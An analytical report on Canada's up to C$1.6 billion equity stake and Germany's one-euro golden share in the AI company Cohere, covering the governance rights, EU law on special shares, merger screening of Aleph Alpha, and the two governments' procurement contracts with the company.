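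Cohere depends on Nvidia more as a supplier than as a shareholder. It needs large numbers of AI chips, and would need just as many if Nvidia sold all its shares. Some of the Canadian public money invested in Cohere may also go to Nvidia, since chips make up much of the cost of an AI data centre. Nvidia would then profit as a supplier from a funding round in which it also invested.

Canada has responded by seeking to have the computing done at home, even on foreign chips. This would be progress. The Logic (2025) reported that in March 2025 Cohere was not training its large language models in Canada because it could not get enough computing power there. A further C$1.7 billion of infrastructure should make training in Canada easier and would bring more of the work under Canadian law.

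The published terms do not require Cohere to use a Canadian data centre company. Some Canadian operators had already criticised Ottawa for financing a project led by the American firm CoreWeave. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst replied that Cohere had chosen CoreWeave through a competitive process, according to BetaKit. That is a fair defence for a company that wants good value, but a government that wanted sovereignty in the stricter sense would also have had to require a provider bound only by Canadian law.

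### How close is Cohere to the strongest models?

At the announcement, Gomez said Canada had "the largest AI company outside the United States and China". The claim was now defensible by valuation, but valuation is a poor measure of what a company's models can do.

No current independent score measures the gap between Cohere's newest models and those of OpenAI or Anthropic, but indirect evidence suggests that Cohere is well behind. Its models tend to be smaller. The government said in its release that Cohere will "now be able to develop far more advanced models", which it would have less reason to emphasise if Cohere were already level with the leaders. Carney also warned at the press conference that the most powerful systems belong to very few companies in very few countries, which does not imply that Canada already has one.

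Critics worry that Canadian ministries and banks will settle for a worse product because it is Canadian. The gap in quality may grow as customers give AI longer and more complicated work, where a weaker model makes more mistakes that somebody has to find. C$7 billion would help Cohere catch up, but the leading laboratories keep improving too, and Cohere has to divide the money between research, computing power and foreign expansion.

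Cohere argues that its customers are buying software they can run in an environment they control. Sacra estimates that these private deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue. A bank that isn't allowed to send its files to an outside service can't use a model available only through one, however good the model is. It needs the best model it can run under its own rules, and Cohere could provide that without matching OpenAI.

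This is a good argument for buying from Cohere, but a less convincing one for valuing it at C$35.7 billion. Customers who want to run AI on their own machines can also download open models from other developers, often for free, and pay someone to install them. The leading American companies could offer more private deployments too. Cohere's smaller models may be exactly what a ministry needs but still be easier to replace than the share price reflects.

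Before buying more shares, Canada could ask for independent tests that compare Cohere's models with the best available open models on the work Cohere's customers do, such as searching confidential documents in English and French. A good result would justify a later instalment better than a count of new employees would.

### More stakes to come

Solomon told BetaKit after the announcement that Cohere would not be a one-off. The Tech Growth Fund is due to take stakes in small and medium-sized companies, and Champagne expects the state to become "more involved" in strategic industries. The planned sovereign wealth fund would invest in Canadian companies and projects alongside private investors.

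The Cohere agreement also matters as a precedent, because the next company's lawyers will want to copy it. If Cohere has accepted real penalties for missing its targets, Ottawa can demand the same from others. If it obtained up to C$1.6 billion for promises that Canada can't enforce after the last payment, other companies will ask for the same terms, and they are more likely to learn those terms than the taxpayers funding the share purchase.

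## Germany's one-euro stake and special rights in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, four weeks after Carney's announcement in Montréal, Germany's digital ministry confirmed a report in the news magazine *Der Spiegel* that the federal government would take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic euro. This was a much cheaper form of support than Canada's. The finance ministry had approved the stake, which comes with extensive special rights, according to *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*. The government was also considering a larger stake.

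At Cohere's latest valuation, one euro would normally buy about one 21-billionth of the company. Germany's influence therefore depends entirely on the special rights, which the ministry has described only in general terms.

### What the ministry confirmed

Both the dpa report and *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026) say the government "wants to" take the stake. The purchase follows the approval, so Germany may not have owned any of Cohere on the day the news came out.

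The finance ministry was involved because German budget law requires its consent when another ministry wants the federal government to buy shares in a company. The law also requires an important federal interest that the government could not pursue better in another way, and "appropriate influence" over the company, particularly on its supervisory board. An ordinary one-euro holding would not have given the government enough influence, so the special rights probably made the purchase legal as well as worthwhile.

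A spokesman for the digital ministry said Germany was getting "concrete governance guarantees" that protect the goal of digital sovereignty. He gave four subjects on which Cohere is making commitments:

- helping to make Germany more competitive in AI
- jobs in Germany
- research and development in Germany
- investment in Germany

These are obligations on the company, whereas a special right lets the state act, for example by refusing consent to a sale. The spokesman described the obligations in some detail but said almost nothing about the special rights. He also gave no figures, while Canada got a number and a date. The German verb he used for jobs, research and investment, *sichern*, can mean protecting what already exists, so Cohere might keep its word without hiring anyone.

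Most of what a lawyer would want to know about the special rights is still missing:

- whether Germany can veto a sale of the whole company, or only of its German business
- whether it gets a board seat, an observer on the board or just regular reports
- whether the share is in the Canadian parent company or in a German subsidiary
- how long the rights last
- what Germany can do if Cohere breaks a promise

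Germany's stake may be in either the parent company or its subsidiary Aleph Alpha, and the difference matters because a veto in the parent could affect the whole business, while one in the subsidiary would protect only the Heidelberg operation. dpa describes a stake in "Cohere", which suggests the parent in Toronto. The one-euro price suggests Aleph Alpha, which is a GmbH, the usual German form of private limited company, because one euro is the smallest nominal value German law allows for a GmbH share. But the price is weak evidence, since one euro is also the usual price in a symbolic sale.

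### The larger stake

*Symbolischer Preis, großer Einfluss* (2026) describes the second investment as "significantly" larger than the first, which costs one euro. The ministry's spokesman described it as an option under review and gave no sum or date. A purchase of any size would need money from the federal budget, and therefore the Bundestag's consent.

Matching Canada's maximum of C$1.6 billion would cost Germany about €950 million, at the exchange rate Schwarz Group used in April. That is a lot for a digital ministry, but the German state has recently been willing to pay more for companies it considers strategic. It is paying €6.6 billion for a stake in the Franco-German arms maker KNDS, according to parliamentary sources whom *Der Spiegel* cites in *Bericht* (2026).

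A larger stake would give the German government a meaningful share of Cohere's profits and losses, which its one-euro stake does not. It would also increase foreign ownership of a company that Canadians want to keep Canadian, so Ottawa might well prefer Germany to stay at one euro.

### How one euro can carry a veto

In most companies, votes are proportional to shares, so a holder of 5% has 5% of the votes and can be outvoted by the rest. Germany's stake in Commerzbank, one of the country's largest banks, shows how little power an ordinary stake gives in a takeover. Noss (2026) reports in *Bund lehnt Übernahmeangebot von UniCredit für Commerzbank ab* that the state was the second-largest shareholder when it rejected an offer from the Italian bank UniCredit in June 2026. As a shareholder, it could refuse to sell its own shares but could not stop others from selling theirs.

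A golden share works differently because the company's own rules separate power from capital. The usual construction goes roughly like this:

1. The company creates a new class of shares with a single share in it, and issues that share to the state.
2. The articles of association, which are the company's basic rules, list decisions that need the consent of whoever holds the share. These might include selling the company, moving its headquarters or closing a research centre.
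3. The articles also forbid changing that list without the holder's consent. Without this step, the other shareholders could vote the veto away the following week.
4. The company has to tell the holder about such decisions in advance, since a veto is of little use to a government that learns of a sale from the newspaper.
5. The state cannot pass the share on to somebody else, or the rights lapse if it does.

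Other shareholders have to agree to this, even though a buyer will pay less for a company if a government may forbid the purchase. Cohere's investors presumably thought that German approval, German customers or both were worth the lower price.

Rights in the articles probably justify taking a one-euro stake for a government worried about who will own Cohere in ten years, because they apply to every later shareholder. Germany could have asked for a contract instead, but it would bind only the parties that signed it. A court can also treat a decision as invalid if it was made without the consent the articles require, whereas for a breach of contract it may award money and let the decision stand.

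Germany's one-euro stake has a close precedent in Britain. When Britain privatised its airports operator, BAA, in 1987, the government kept a special share with a nominal value of one pound. BAA's articles of association required the government's consent before the company could dispose of certain airports, and prevented any other shareholder from holding more than 15% of the votes. The government could therefore block a takeover even though it had almost no money in the company.

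### What EU law allows

The European Court of Justice struck down the BAA share in 2003, ruling that it broke the EU rules on free movement of capital. The European Commission had brought the case against Britain, then a member state. The court reasoned that investors are less likely to buy shares if a government can cap their votes or block their plans. Britain had argued that the share was an ordinary company-law arrangement that any private shareholder might negotiate. The court disagreed because Britain had acted as a government when it created these powers.

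Golden shares can still be legal. In 2002 the same court had accepted Belgium's special shares in two gas companies. Belgium's ministers could object to decisions about pipelines and other strategic assets only if those decisions threatened the country's energy supply. They had to act within a short deadline, and the companies could challenge their objections in court. Lawyers conclude from cases like these that a special right must serve a real public interest such as security, go no further than necessary, and follow criteria that investors can know beforehand.

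Germany too has lost under this test. In 2007 the court struck down parts of a special law on Volkswagen, including a provision that let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Germany had argued that the law protected workers. The court was willing to consider that reason but found that Germany had not shown why it needed those particular powers.

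This is awkward for the Cohere stake, because jobs, research and investment in Germany are mostly economic aims, and the court has been sceptical of economic reasons for restricting investors. A veto over moving the software that the German military uses would be much easier to defend than a veto over closing an office. The ministry's phrase "digital sovereignty" could cover either. Criteria that nobody outside the deal has seen would also be hard to reconcile with the requirement that investors know them beforehand.

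Germany has some good replies to a challenge under EU law. Cohere is a private company and may have agreed to the special rights freely, without a special law like the one for Volkswagen. If the share is in the Canadian parent, Canadian company law governs it and an EU court would have less of a role, though EU rules on capital also cover investment to and from other countries. Someone would also have to bring a case, and the European Commission may not be eager to sue Germany for trying to rely less on American technology, which the Commission has urged Europe to do for the last few years.

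### Were the safeguards the price of approval?

Cohere announced "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in the subheading of its September release. Ten weeks later the ministry described "governance guarantees" that protect "the goal of digital sovereignty". The wording is so similar that the two are very probably the same arrangement, or at least came out of the same talks. If so, Cohere and the German government had agreed on the outline by the time Cohere signed with Aleph Alpha, and the one-euro stake is the legal form of that arrangement.

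It is harder to establish whether Germany demanded this in exchange for clearing the takeover. The economics ministry, which screens foreign investment, is responsible for that clearance, so the finance ministry's approval of the state's share purchase doesn't answer the question.

Under the screening rules, the economics ministry can examine any purchase of 25% or more of a German company by a buyer from outside the EU. In 2021 Germany lowered that threshold to 20% for certain AI developers, and it is 10% for makers of some military goods. Cohere is buying all of Aleph Alpha, which exceeds all three thresholds. The ministry can allow a deal, forbid it, or allow it on conditions, which it often sets out in a contract with the buyer. Typical conditions require the buyer to keep a site open, protect sensitive data or continue supplying the German state.

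The Cohere guarantees look like conditions of this kind, and the government had good reason to ask for them while it could still block the merger. The timing also fits. If the companies filed at signing on 16 September, the economics ministry's two-month initial review would have ended in mid-November, shortly before *Der Spiegel*'s report.

But the digital ministry presented the guarantees as coming with Germany's stake and, in dpa's account, did not connect them with the screening. The government had also wanted the merger from the start, so it couldn't very convincingly threaten to forbid it. In April, heise online's *A political marriage?* relayed a *Handelsblatt* report that Berlin was actively supporting the talks and planned to become a key customer. Cohere may have offered the safeguards early to please a future customer and to spare a friendly minister embarrassment at home.

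The most likely explanation is a mixture, in which nobody had to make a formal threat because everyone knew approval was pending. If the promises are conditions of clearance, the economics ministry can enforce them, with fines if necessary, but if they exist only in the company's articles, Germany would have to rely on its rights as a shareholder.

### Approvals and closing

The deal still needed regulatory approval in September, but neither Cohere nor Digital Journal's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (2026) named the regulators. In the spring, Claw Times, a small news site that cites BetaKit, reported that the deal needed approval from Aleph Alpha's shareholders, the German government and possibly the European Union.

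Competition authorities are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The EU reviews mergers automatically only if the companies have combined worldwide sales of at least €2.5 billion, and Germany's threshold is €500 million. Cohere's revenue in 2025 was around €200 million, and Aleph Alpha's was surely much smaller. The two companies would meet those thresholds only if a regulator decided that Schwarz Group would share control of the merged company, in which case Schwarz Group's sales, including Lidl's across Europe, would also count.

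The EU could also examine the merger under a law on foreign subsidies that took effect in 2023. The law lets the Commission review purchases of European companies by buyers with money from governments outside the EU, which includes Canada's commitment to Cohere. Companies have to notify the Commission only if the target has at least €500 million in EU sales, and Aleph Alpha's sales are far lower. The Commission can ask to review smaller deals, but there is no sign that it has done so here, and a request would be odd so soon after it proposed associate membership to Canada.

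The companies' target for closing the merger was the end of 2026. It had probably not closed by 26 November, when dpa still described a combination that they "had agreed" and did not mention clearance or completion, although several outlets were already calling Cohere a "Canadian-German" company. A buyer is not allowed to complete a deal of this kind until the economics ministry has cleared it, so an announcement of the closing would also mean that Germany had approved the merger.

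Germany's one-euro stake is the only public support so far that would make little sense without the merger. If the merger fell through, Cohere would have no German research centre to protect, and most of Germany's guarantees would have nothing to apply to. Canada's investment would still make sense without Aleph Alpha.

### The two instruments side by side

| | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to C$1.6 billion, in stages | One euro; larger stake under review |
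| Rights | Regular reports; no others published | "Extensive special rights", with no public list |
| Company's promises | 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure by 2030; headquarters and incorporation in Canada | Jobs, research, investment and competitiveness in Germany; no figures or dates |
| Enforcement | Withholding later payments; any other penalties unknown | Unknown; probably a right to refuse consent |
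| Disclosure | Government release with the main promises; no percentage | Ministry's confirmation of a press report |
| Financial risk | Large | None |

Canada paid for a share in Cohere's success and attached some conditions, while Germany paid one euro for special powers. Canada could not easily have demanded such powers for a euro, because it had no takeover to approve. Germany did, and it had little reason to pay more for influence it could get in exchange for its consent.

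Canada's leverage shrinks with every payment, but Germany's rights will not weaken over time if they are in the articles and have no end date. A company's management tends to worry most about whoever can hurt it soonest, which for the next few years is likely to be the Canadian government.

### If an American company bid for Cohere

Suppose an American technology company offered to buy Cohere for US$40 billion after the merger closed. Cohere's last valuation was about US$25.5 billion, so most shareholders would be tempted.

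Canada's stake of 4% or 5% would not be enough on its own to block the sale. Shareholder agreements at private companies often force small shareholders to sell once a large majority has accepted an offer, and it is unclear whether Canada has an exemption. The "promise to stay Canadian" in the headline of Potter's *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (2026) would not help much either, because it covers incorporation and headquarters but not ownership.

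Ottawa's main power to block the sale is still the Investment Canada Act, which does not depend on owning shares. The investment, however, gives Ottawa a financial reason to allow the sale. Canada's C$1.6 billion of shares, once fully paid, would be worth about C$2.5 billion at the American price, so a finance minister who blocked the sale would be turning down a profit of about C$900 million for taxpayers.

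Germany would have no such financial incentive to allow the sale, because its one-euro stake would be worth only about €1.57. If its special rights include a veto over any change of control of the parent company, it could block the whole sale alone. If they cover only the German business, it could insist that the buyer leave the Heidelberg operations unchanged, but it couldn't stop an American buyer from taking over those in Toronto. German investment screening covers indirect purchases, so it would also apply to a buyer acquiring Aleph Alpha through Cohere, but again only to the German business.

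Both governments have said that they want an alternative to the American giants, so they would probably begin on the same side. A compromise could divide them. The American buyer might offer to sell the German business to Schwarz Group and keep the rest. Germany could consent because it would again have a German-owned AI company, now with Cohere's technology, but Canada would lose its champion. Alternatively, Canada might accept the bid in return for a huge data centre in Ontario, and Germany might refuse.

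It would be strange for Canada to have accepted a German veto over the parent company, because a foreign government could then overrule Cohere's owners, including the Canadian government. If sovereignty is defined by ownership and control, the veto would make Cohere slightly less Canadian than it was before the merger. A complete answer to Leslyn Lewis's question about a sale of Cohere now has to account for Germany.

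### If research had to shrink

A shortage of cash would set the two governments against each other more directly than a takeover bid, which would at least bring them money or a common opponent. They could clash, for example, if Cohere had to cut 200 research jobs in 2028 and could take them from either Toronto or Heidelberg.

Cuts in Toronto would put the company further from its Canadian jobs target. If Ottawa still had payments to make, it could withhold them, which would immediately hurt a company short of cash. Cuts in Heidelberg would break, or at least strain, the promise to secure research in Germany. Berlin has no payment to withhold, but it could threaten to drop the larger stake, if that was still on offer, or to place its orders elsewhere. It might also have a right to refuse consent.

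Germany's right to refuse protects the Heidelberg research centre less than it protects against a takeover. A takeover requires a formal decision that Germany can block, but the centre could shrink without one if Cohere left posts empty when people resigned or gave the interesting projects to Toronto. Although the veto can keep the office open, Germany would have needed a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget to keep researchers there, and the ministry has mentioned neither.

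If Cohere cut jobs while Canada still had money to pay it, it would probably cut them in Heidelberg. Once Canada had paid in full, the choice would be more open. Aidan Gomez promised in April that Aleph Alpha's workforce would grow, and he may well mean it, but the published terms give him a stronger reason to keep his promise to Canada.

### German criticism, and some replies

Before the stake became known, German critics had mostly objected to the takeover. *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, from the investment newsletter hightechinvesting, calls the deal closer to an emergency sale than a merger. It argues that the capital structure shows a takeover even when the press release avoids the word. The reported share split and Aleph Alpha's recent history support this.

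The special rights do not answer that criticism, because they leave the ownership unchanged, but they may limit what the new owner can do with the company. Supporters can also point out that Aleph Alpha was unlikely to thrive independently. If it was going to need a buyer anyway, a Canadian one that keeps the Heidelberg office and gives the government a say is a fairly good result.

A second objection is that Germany should have put its effort into a European supplier, which it has partly done. The digital ministry (BMDS) planned a partnership with France, Mistral and the German software company SAP. The four were to sign a binding framework agreement on governance and financing by mid-2026, and to bring AI into public administrations between 2026 and 2030. Germany was preparing this agreement with Mistral while it sought special rights in Cohere, which is sensible insurance. The planned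 partnership also means that Cohere cannot count on being Berlin's only preferred supplier, which may have made it more willing to offer guarantees.

The stake also does not change which country's law binds Cohere. The company would still have to obey a Canadian court, whatever Germany could veto at a shareholders' meeting. To protect itself against such court orders, a German authority would have to rely on how it runs the software, preferably on machines in Germany that Cohere cannot access. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, made a similar promise in April, telling Mukherjee and Ersen that the company would "commit to working with European infrastructure" and maintain Europe's sovereignty requirements. dpa reports that Cohere is designing its technology to work without the big American data centre operators and is aiming it at fields such as defence, energy and health care.

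Another concern is how many roles the German government now has. It encouraged the merger, has to approve it, will own a share with special powers and intends to buy the product. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada raised the same concern about Ottawa. The problem is milder in Germany in one respect, because a government with a one-euro stake loses nothing on its shares if it regulates Cohere strictly or buys from a competitor. That would change if it went ahead with the larger stake.

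## What the two governments buy from the company

Canada and Germany both want to be customers of Cohere as well as shareholders. Canada has committed up to C$1.6 billion for shares, but its three published contracts with the company so far total only C$2.34 million before tax. Germany plans to become a large early buyer but has not said publicly how much it would spend.

A memorandum doesn't oblige anyone to buy. In a pilot, a department tries a product, sometimes for free. A framework agreement or supplier list sets who may sell and on what terms, but the supplier is paid only when a government places an order. Press releases about public purchasing tend to make all of these sound like sales.

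### An intelligence agency and some defence companies

Cohere's earliest known federal customer is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's cyber intelligence agency. In *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal*, Hemmadi (2025) found the contract in an October 2024 memo that officials wrote for then prime minister Justin Trudeau before a meeting with Aidan Gomez. CSE does not comment on its contracts, citing national security, so the contract's price, the work it covers and whether it is still running are unknown.

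The memo does give a likely reason for the agency's interest. Cohere can install its models on a customer's own machines, "air gapped" from the original, with no connection between the two. Cohere's terms of use banned customers from making or operating weapons but did not rule out military or intelligence work in general. David Ferris, Cohere's head of global public sector business, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that language models could sort through satellite images and transcripts of intercepted conversations. He was describing what the technology can do, which is weak evidence of what CSE bought.

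Cohere has also formed partnerships with the defence companies Hanwha, Saab, Thales and TKMS, all of which have sold or are trying to sell to the Canadian Armed Forces. Trinh lists TKMS, a German submarine maker, as a customer too. These deals are private, so Canada would pay for Cohere's software through them only if it bought equipment or services that included the software.

### The memorandum of August 2025

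On 19 August 2025, Evan Solomon and Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for procurement, signed a memorandum with Cohere. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), the memorandum was meant to help build the country's AI industry and the government's own AI services. Cohere (2025) announced that it would "transform the public sector".

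The plans Solomon's spokesperson described fell well short of an order. The government had made no financial commitment, and the plans included "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools as it seeks to adopt more*).

Solomon later told MPs that the memorandum was the first of its kind, according to the House of Commons transcript. When a committee asked what such documents were for, Mark Schaan, a senior official, called them a "signalling mechanism". He said they show other departments a company's strategic value, and that procurement is a separate step. Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli replied that somebody watching at home "would have no clue what you just said", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

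Schaan's answer was clearer than Baldinelli acknowledged, but it should worry Cohere's competitors. Even if a memorandum doesn't create any purchases itself, it can influence them, because an official choosing between two AI products will know which supplier has two ministers' signatures.

In December 2025, Ottawa signed a memorandum similar to its one with Cohere with the Montréal company Coveo, to explore Coveo's search and AI tools (Government of Canada, *Canada signs memorandum of understanding with Coveo to advance AI innovation*, 2025). In June 2026, Cohere signed an exploratory agreement with Québec on AI in the province's public service (McLauchlan, *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*, 2026).

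### Three Canadian orders

Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, placed the first public order eleven weeks after the memorandum. It paid C$339,000 for one year of access to Command A, Cohere's main language model at the time, starting on 6 November 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Contract Details*. The model was for CANChat, the government's own version of ChatGPT.

A department spokesperson says in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026) that the price is a flat fee for one "instance", a single running copy of the model, on approved machines in Canada. About 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up for CANChat by February 2026, and they could choose Cohere's model or models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The department planned to spend C$2.17 billion on federal IT that year, more than 6,000 times as much as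 it paid Cohere.

A later entry in the Government of Canada's *Contract Details* shows that Shared Services bought another one-year software licence in March 2026 for C$1,356,000, exactly four times the price of the first. The entry does not name the product, but the department had said it might need more capacity as CANChat grew, so it may well have bought four more copies of the model at the old price.

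The innovation department placed the other order, for North, Cohere's workplace platform. Hemmadi (2026) reported on 17 April in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* that up to 1,400 of the department's roughly 5,900 employees were to use North for searching, summarising, drafting and automating tasks. Neither side would give the price.

Two federal records give different values for what is almost certainly one order, taxed differently by two offices. The department's entry in the Government of Canada's *Contract Details* lists C$949,200, while *PR22111*, an award notice on the federal tender site CanadaBuys, lists C$965,790. Both give the same contract period, 31 March 2026 to 30 March 2027. Departments publish contract values with tax included, according to the Government of Canada's *Search Government Contracts over $10,000*. Removing Ontario's 13% sales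 tax from the lower figure leaves C$840,000, and so does removing Québec's combined 14.975% from the higher one. The procurement office that issued the notice is in Gatineau, Québec.

At C$840,000 for 1,400 people, North costs C$600 per user per year. If fewer people use it, the real cost per user is higher.

This order is the best evidence that a department wanted Cohere's product on its merits. The innovation department hosted a demonstration of North in May 2025, and its IT staff then tested it. The department was already using a Cohere model in ParlBrief, which transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings. But the department's ministers have also been Cohere's loudest promoters, so an order from the tax agency would be stronger evidence.

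The Canadian government has not reserved its AI spending for Cohere. Shared Services Canada approved a short list of suppliers of AI productivity tools that included IBM, Microsoft and OpenText but not Cohere, and planned to reopen it in spring 2026 so that Cohere and others could apply. It is unclear whether Cohere was added. In October, Collins (2026) reported in *Disguise Canadian?* that three companies with contracts to help develop a federal procurement chatbot had their headquarters abroad, although the government had described them as Ottawa-based.

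### Aleph Alpha's public customers

Aleph Alpha's best-known work for German public authorities is F13, a text assistant that Baden-Württemberg began testing with the company in 2023. Officials use it to summarise documents and draft notes.

The value of the German contracts is harder to establish. Canada publishes every federal contract worth more than C$10,000, whereas EU law requires a public award notice only for contracts above about €140,000 for a German federal ministry, with a higher threshold for a state government. All three of Cohere's Canadian orders would have exceeded the German federal threshold, but a small German pilot might not.

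| Buyer | Product | Sum, with tax | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Security Establishment | Secret | Secret | By October 2024 | Contract; may have ended |
| Canadian government | Cohere's tools in general | None | August 2025 | Memorandum |
| Shared Services Canada | Command A for CANChat | C$339,000 | November 2025 | One-year order; term over |
| Shared Services Canada | Cohere software | C$1,356,000 | March 2026 | One-year order |
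| Canada's innovation department | North | C$949,200 | March 2026 | One-year order |
| Québec | Possible uses of AI | Unclear | June 2026 | Exploratory memorandum |
| Baden-Württemberg | F13, with Aleph Alpha | Unclear | From 2023 | Began as a pilot; state has a contract |
| German digital ministry | Unclear | Unclear | Before the merger plan | Contract |
| German military | Aleph Alpha's technology | Unclear | Unclear | In use |

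The first CANChat order expired on 5 November 2026. A renewal might not be public yet, because the original contract did not appear in the federal database until late January.

Neither government has publicly promised an order as part of the merger. Canada placed all three of its orders before the companies announced their plan in April 2026. The five commitments that Canada's Prime Minister listed in October are all things Cohere will do for Canada, and none is a purchase. Germany came closer to promising an order. Reports in April described its federal government as a future anchor customer of the merged company, but this is only an intention, and there is no contract or minimum quantity.

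### Why an order can matter more than shares

Selling shares raises cash once and reduces the existing owners' stake, while a customer that renews every year provides repeated income without taking any ownership. In a June 2025 speech reported by Hemmadi, Solomon argued that a government contract also serves as an endorsement that helps a Canadian firm attract foreign investors.

If all of Canada's roughly 350,000 federal public servants had North at the innovation department's price, Cohere would receive C$210 million a year. Investors were valuing the company at 32 or more times its annual recurring revenue. At 32 times, the extra revenue would add about C$6.7 billion to its value, over four times what Canada has committed to spend on shares.

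This calculation overstates the likely effect. A buyer that large would demand a discount, many public servants would have little use for North, and investors tend to pay less for revenue that depends on one customer. Cohere also needs money for computing power before it can build better models, and one-year licences will not pay for that. But the calculation shows why a company might accept awkward conditions from a government that could become its biggest customer.

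### Buying without a competition

Cohere faced no competing bids for any of the three Canadian orders. Federal rules normally require a department to invite bids, with exceptions for emergencies, small purchases, cases where a competition would be against the public interest, and work that only one supplier can do. Shared Services used the last exception for both of its orders, citing "exclusive rights". The award notice for North gives the same reason.

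Cohere's exclusive right to license its software cannot by itself justify a contract without competition, since Microsoft has the same right over its own software. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which Shared Services lists as applying to its orders, also requires that there be no reasonable alternative. That is difficult to argue for CANChat, where employees can choose between four companies' models to draft an email.

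Shared Services could reply that it needed a bilingual Canadian model running on machines in Canada, and that few companies can supply one. It is ordinary to require that a model be bilingual and run in Canada. Requiring that it be Canadian is harder to defend, because a main purpose of these trade agreements is to stop governments from rejecting suppliers for being foreign.

A department that uses the national security exception can restrict a purchase to Canadian companies. Rivals then lose most of their chance to challenge the decision before the Canadian International Trade Tribunal, which normally hears such complaints. Shared Services did not use the exception for either order. It would be easier to justify for an intelligence agency's purchase than for an email assistant.

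The procurement records are not very reliable. The CanadaBuys notice for North lists thirteen trade agreements, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, which a new treaty replaced in 2020, while the innovation department's entry for the same order lists none.

German buyers work under similar limits. Above the EU threshold, they generally have to hold a competition, which Canadian suppliers can enter under the WTO agreement and the Canada–EU trade agreement. A ministry can buy directly from one company if exclusive rights leave no reasonable alternative or if essential security interests require it. It can also require that data stay in Germany or that the supplier have no remote access, but it must apply the same requirements to every bidder, and Mistral could probably meet them too.

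The one-euro stake does not allow the German government to award work directly to Cohere. EU law lets an authority do this with a company that it controls like one of its own departments, but normally only if the company has no private investors, and private investors own most of Cohere.

### The state as anchor customer

Germany's purchasing plans came up again in early November 2026 at the Digital-Gipfel, the federal government's digital summit in Berlin. dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026) reports a goal of quadrupling computing power for AI by 2030, with the state as anchor customer. The site labels the article as AI-assisted, so it is a weak source for the exact target. The anchor-customer claim is more credible because it matches what the German government was reportedly planning in April.

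Which companies would benefit from having the state as an anchor customer depends on what it buys. If it rents computing power, the money goes first to data centre owners, such as Schwarz Group. If it buys models and software, Cohere could benefit directly, but so could Mistral, which Germany was also planning to work with to bring AI into public administration.

The promise would need a budget and a minimum order over several years to be worth much to any of them. A supplier can hire staff or borrow money much more easily with a five-year contract than with a minister's intention to buy.

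### "Team Ja" and "Team Nein"

In *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, a critical report for the Catholic news agency KNA, Menhard (2026) writes that Karsten Wildberger wants to invest above all in AI for the public sector. She also reports that the summit's organisers either did not invite civil-society groups or moved them to side events. Kai Dittmann of the civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte thought the summit left too little room for questions such as whether people can reach an authority online, whether their privacy is safe when they do, and whether they find reliable information.

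These are sensible tests for a government about to buy a lot of software. Menhard adds that AI speeds up a process together with all its mistakes. An office that sends out wrong decisions could use AI to send them out faster.

Wildberger answered by dividing people into "Team Ja" (yes) and "Team Nein" (no). He put those who dwell on the risks in Team Nein and invited everybody to join him in Team Ja. He sees AI as a possible new source of economic growth and fears that Germany will fall behind. Those are reasons to buy AI in general, but they don't help an official decide whether a particular product works.

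Chancellor Friedrich Merz, by contrast, called AI a matter of social policy and spoke of putting people at the centre. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) welcomed this but found that the government's digital policy was mainly industrial policy, while dependence on the big technology companies grew. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, likewise criticised an event that was again about growth and the use of data and missed the chance to discuss how society should regulate AI.

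Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, raised the objection most relevant to Cohere, that only open-source models and applications give users full control. Menhard applies this to the alliance with Canada, and writes that its main result so far is that a closed-source Canadian company bought Aleph Alpha. Her criticism is a little unfair, since the two governments have also promised LawZero up to C$300 million, and private companies negotiated the merger.

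Horstmann's argument about control is stronger. A ministry that installs Cohere's model on its own servers keeps its data in-house, but it still needs a licence, and Canada's licences last one year. With an open model, it could keep using the software after a dispute with the supplier and hire another company to maintain it. Cohere's supporters can answer that a ministry also needs support when the system fails, but other companies can sell that support for open models, and the members of Horstmann's association want to sell it.

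### Shareholder, customer and regulator

A government that owns part of its supplier has a reason to buy from it even when another product is better. With a 4.5% stake, Canada would gain about C$300 million of the C$6.7 billion that giving every public servant North would add to the company's value, which is more than the software would cost for a year. The gain would exist only on paper and might disappear if the orders stopped. But it could still tempt a finance minister, and a competitor that lost the business would point it out.

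Both countries generally allow a government to own shares in a company that bids for its contracts, and state-owned companies often compete for public contracts. The law focuses on whether the buyer treats bidders equally and whether the officials involved have a personal interest. Germany's conflict of interest is more political than financial, because Wildberger's ministry promoted the merger and is also a customer.

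In Canada the argument has been mostly about individuals. Patrick Pichette, who joined Cohere's board in 2025 and left it to run Digital Transformation Canada, takes a salary of C$1 a year and plans to give his government stipend to charity, according to *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (Morrison, 2026). The difficulty is his investments, which may include Cohere, rather than his pay. The chief operating officer decides about Cohere in his place but still reports to him.

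A week after Pichette's hearing, the Conservative MP Gabriel Hardy suggested in the House of Commons that Mark Carney had conflicts of interest over Cohere and the satellite company Telesat. The minister Jill McKnight replied that Canada needs to build and that Cohere would create jobs, but did not address the accusation. *QP* (Smith, 2026), a parliamentary journalist's blog post, calls the conflicts "perceived" in its title and mentions no evidence for the claim about Cohere.

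The more useful safeguard for purchasing would be an open competition in which officials with no role in the investment compare Cohere's products with others on the same tasks. Cohere might lose some orders, but the ones it won would be much better advertising in Berlin than three contracts that no one else could bid for.
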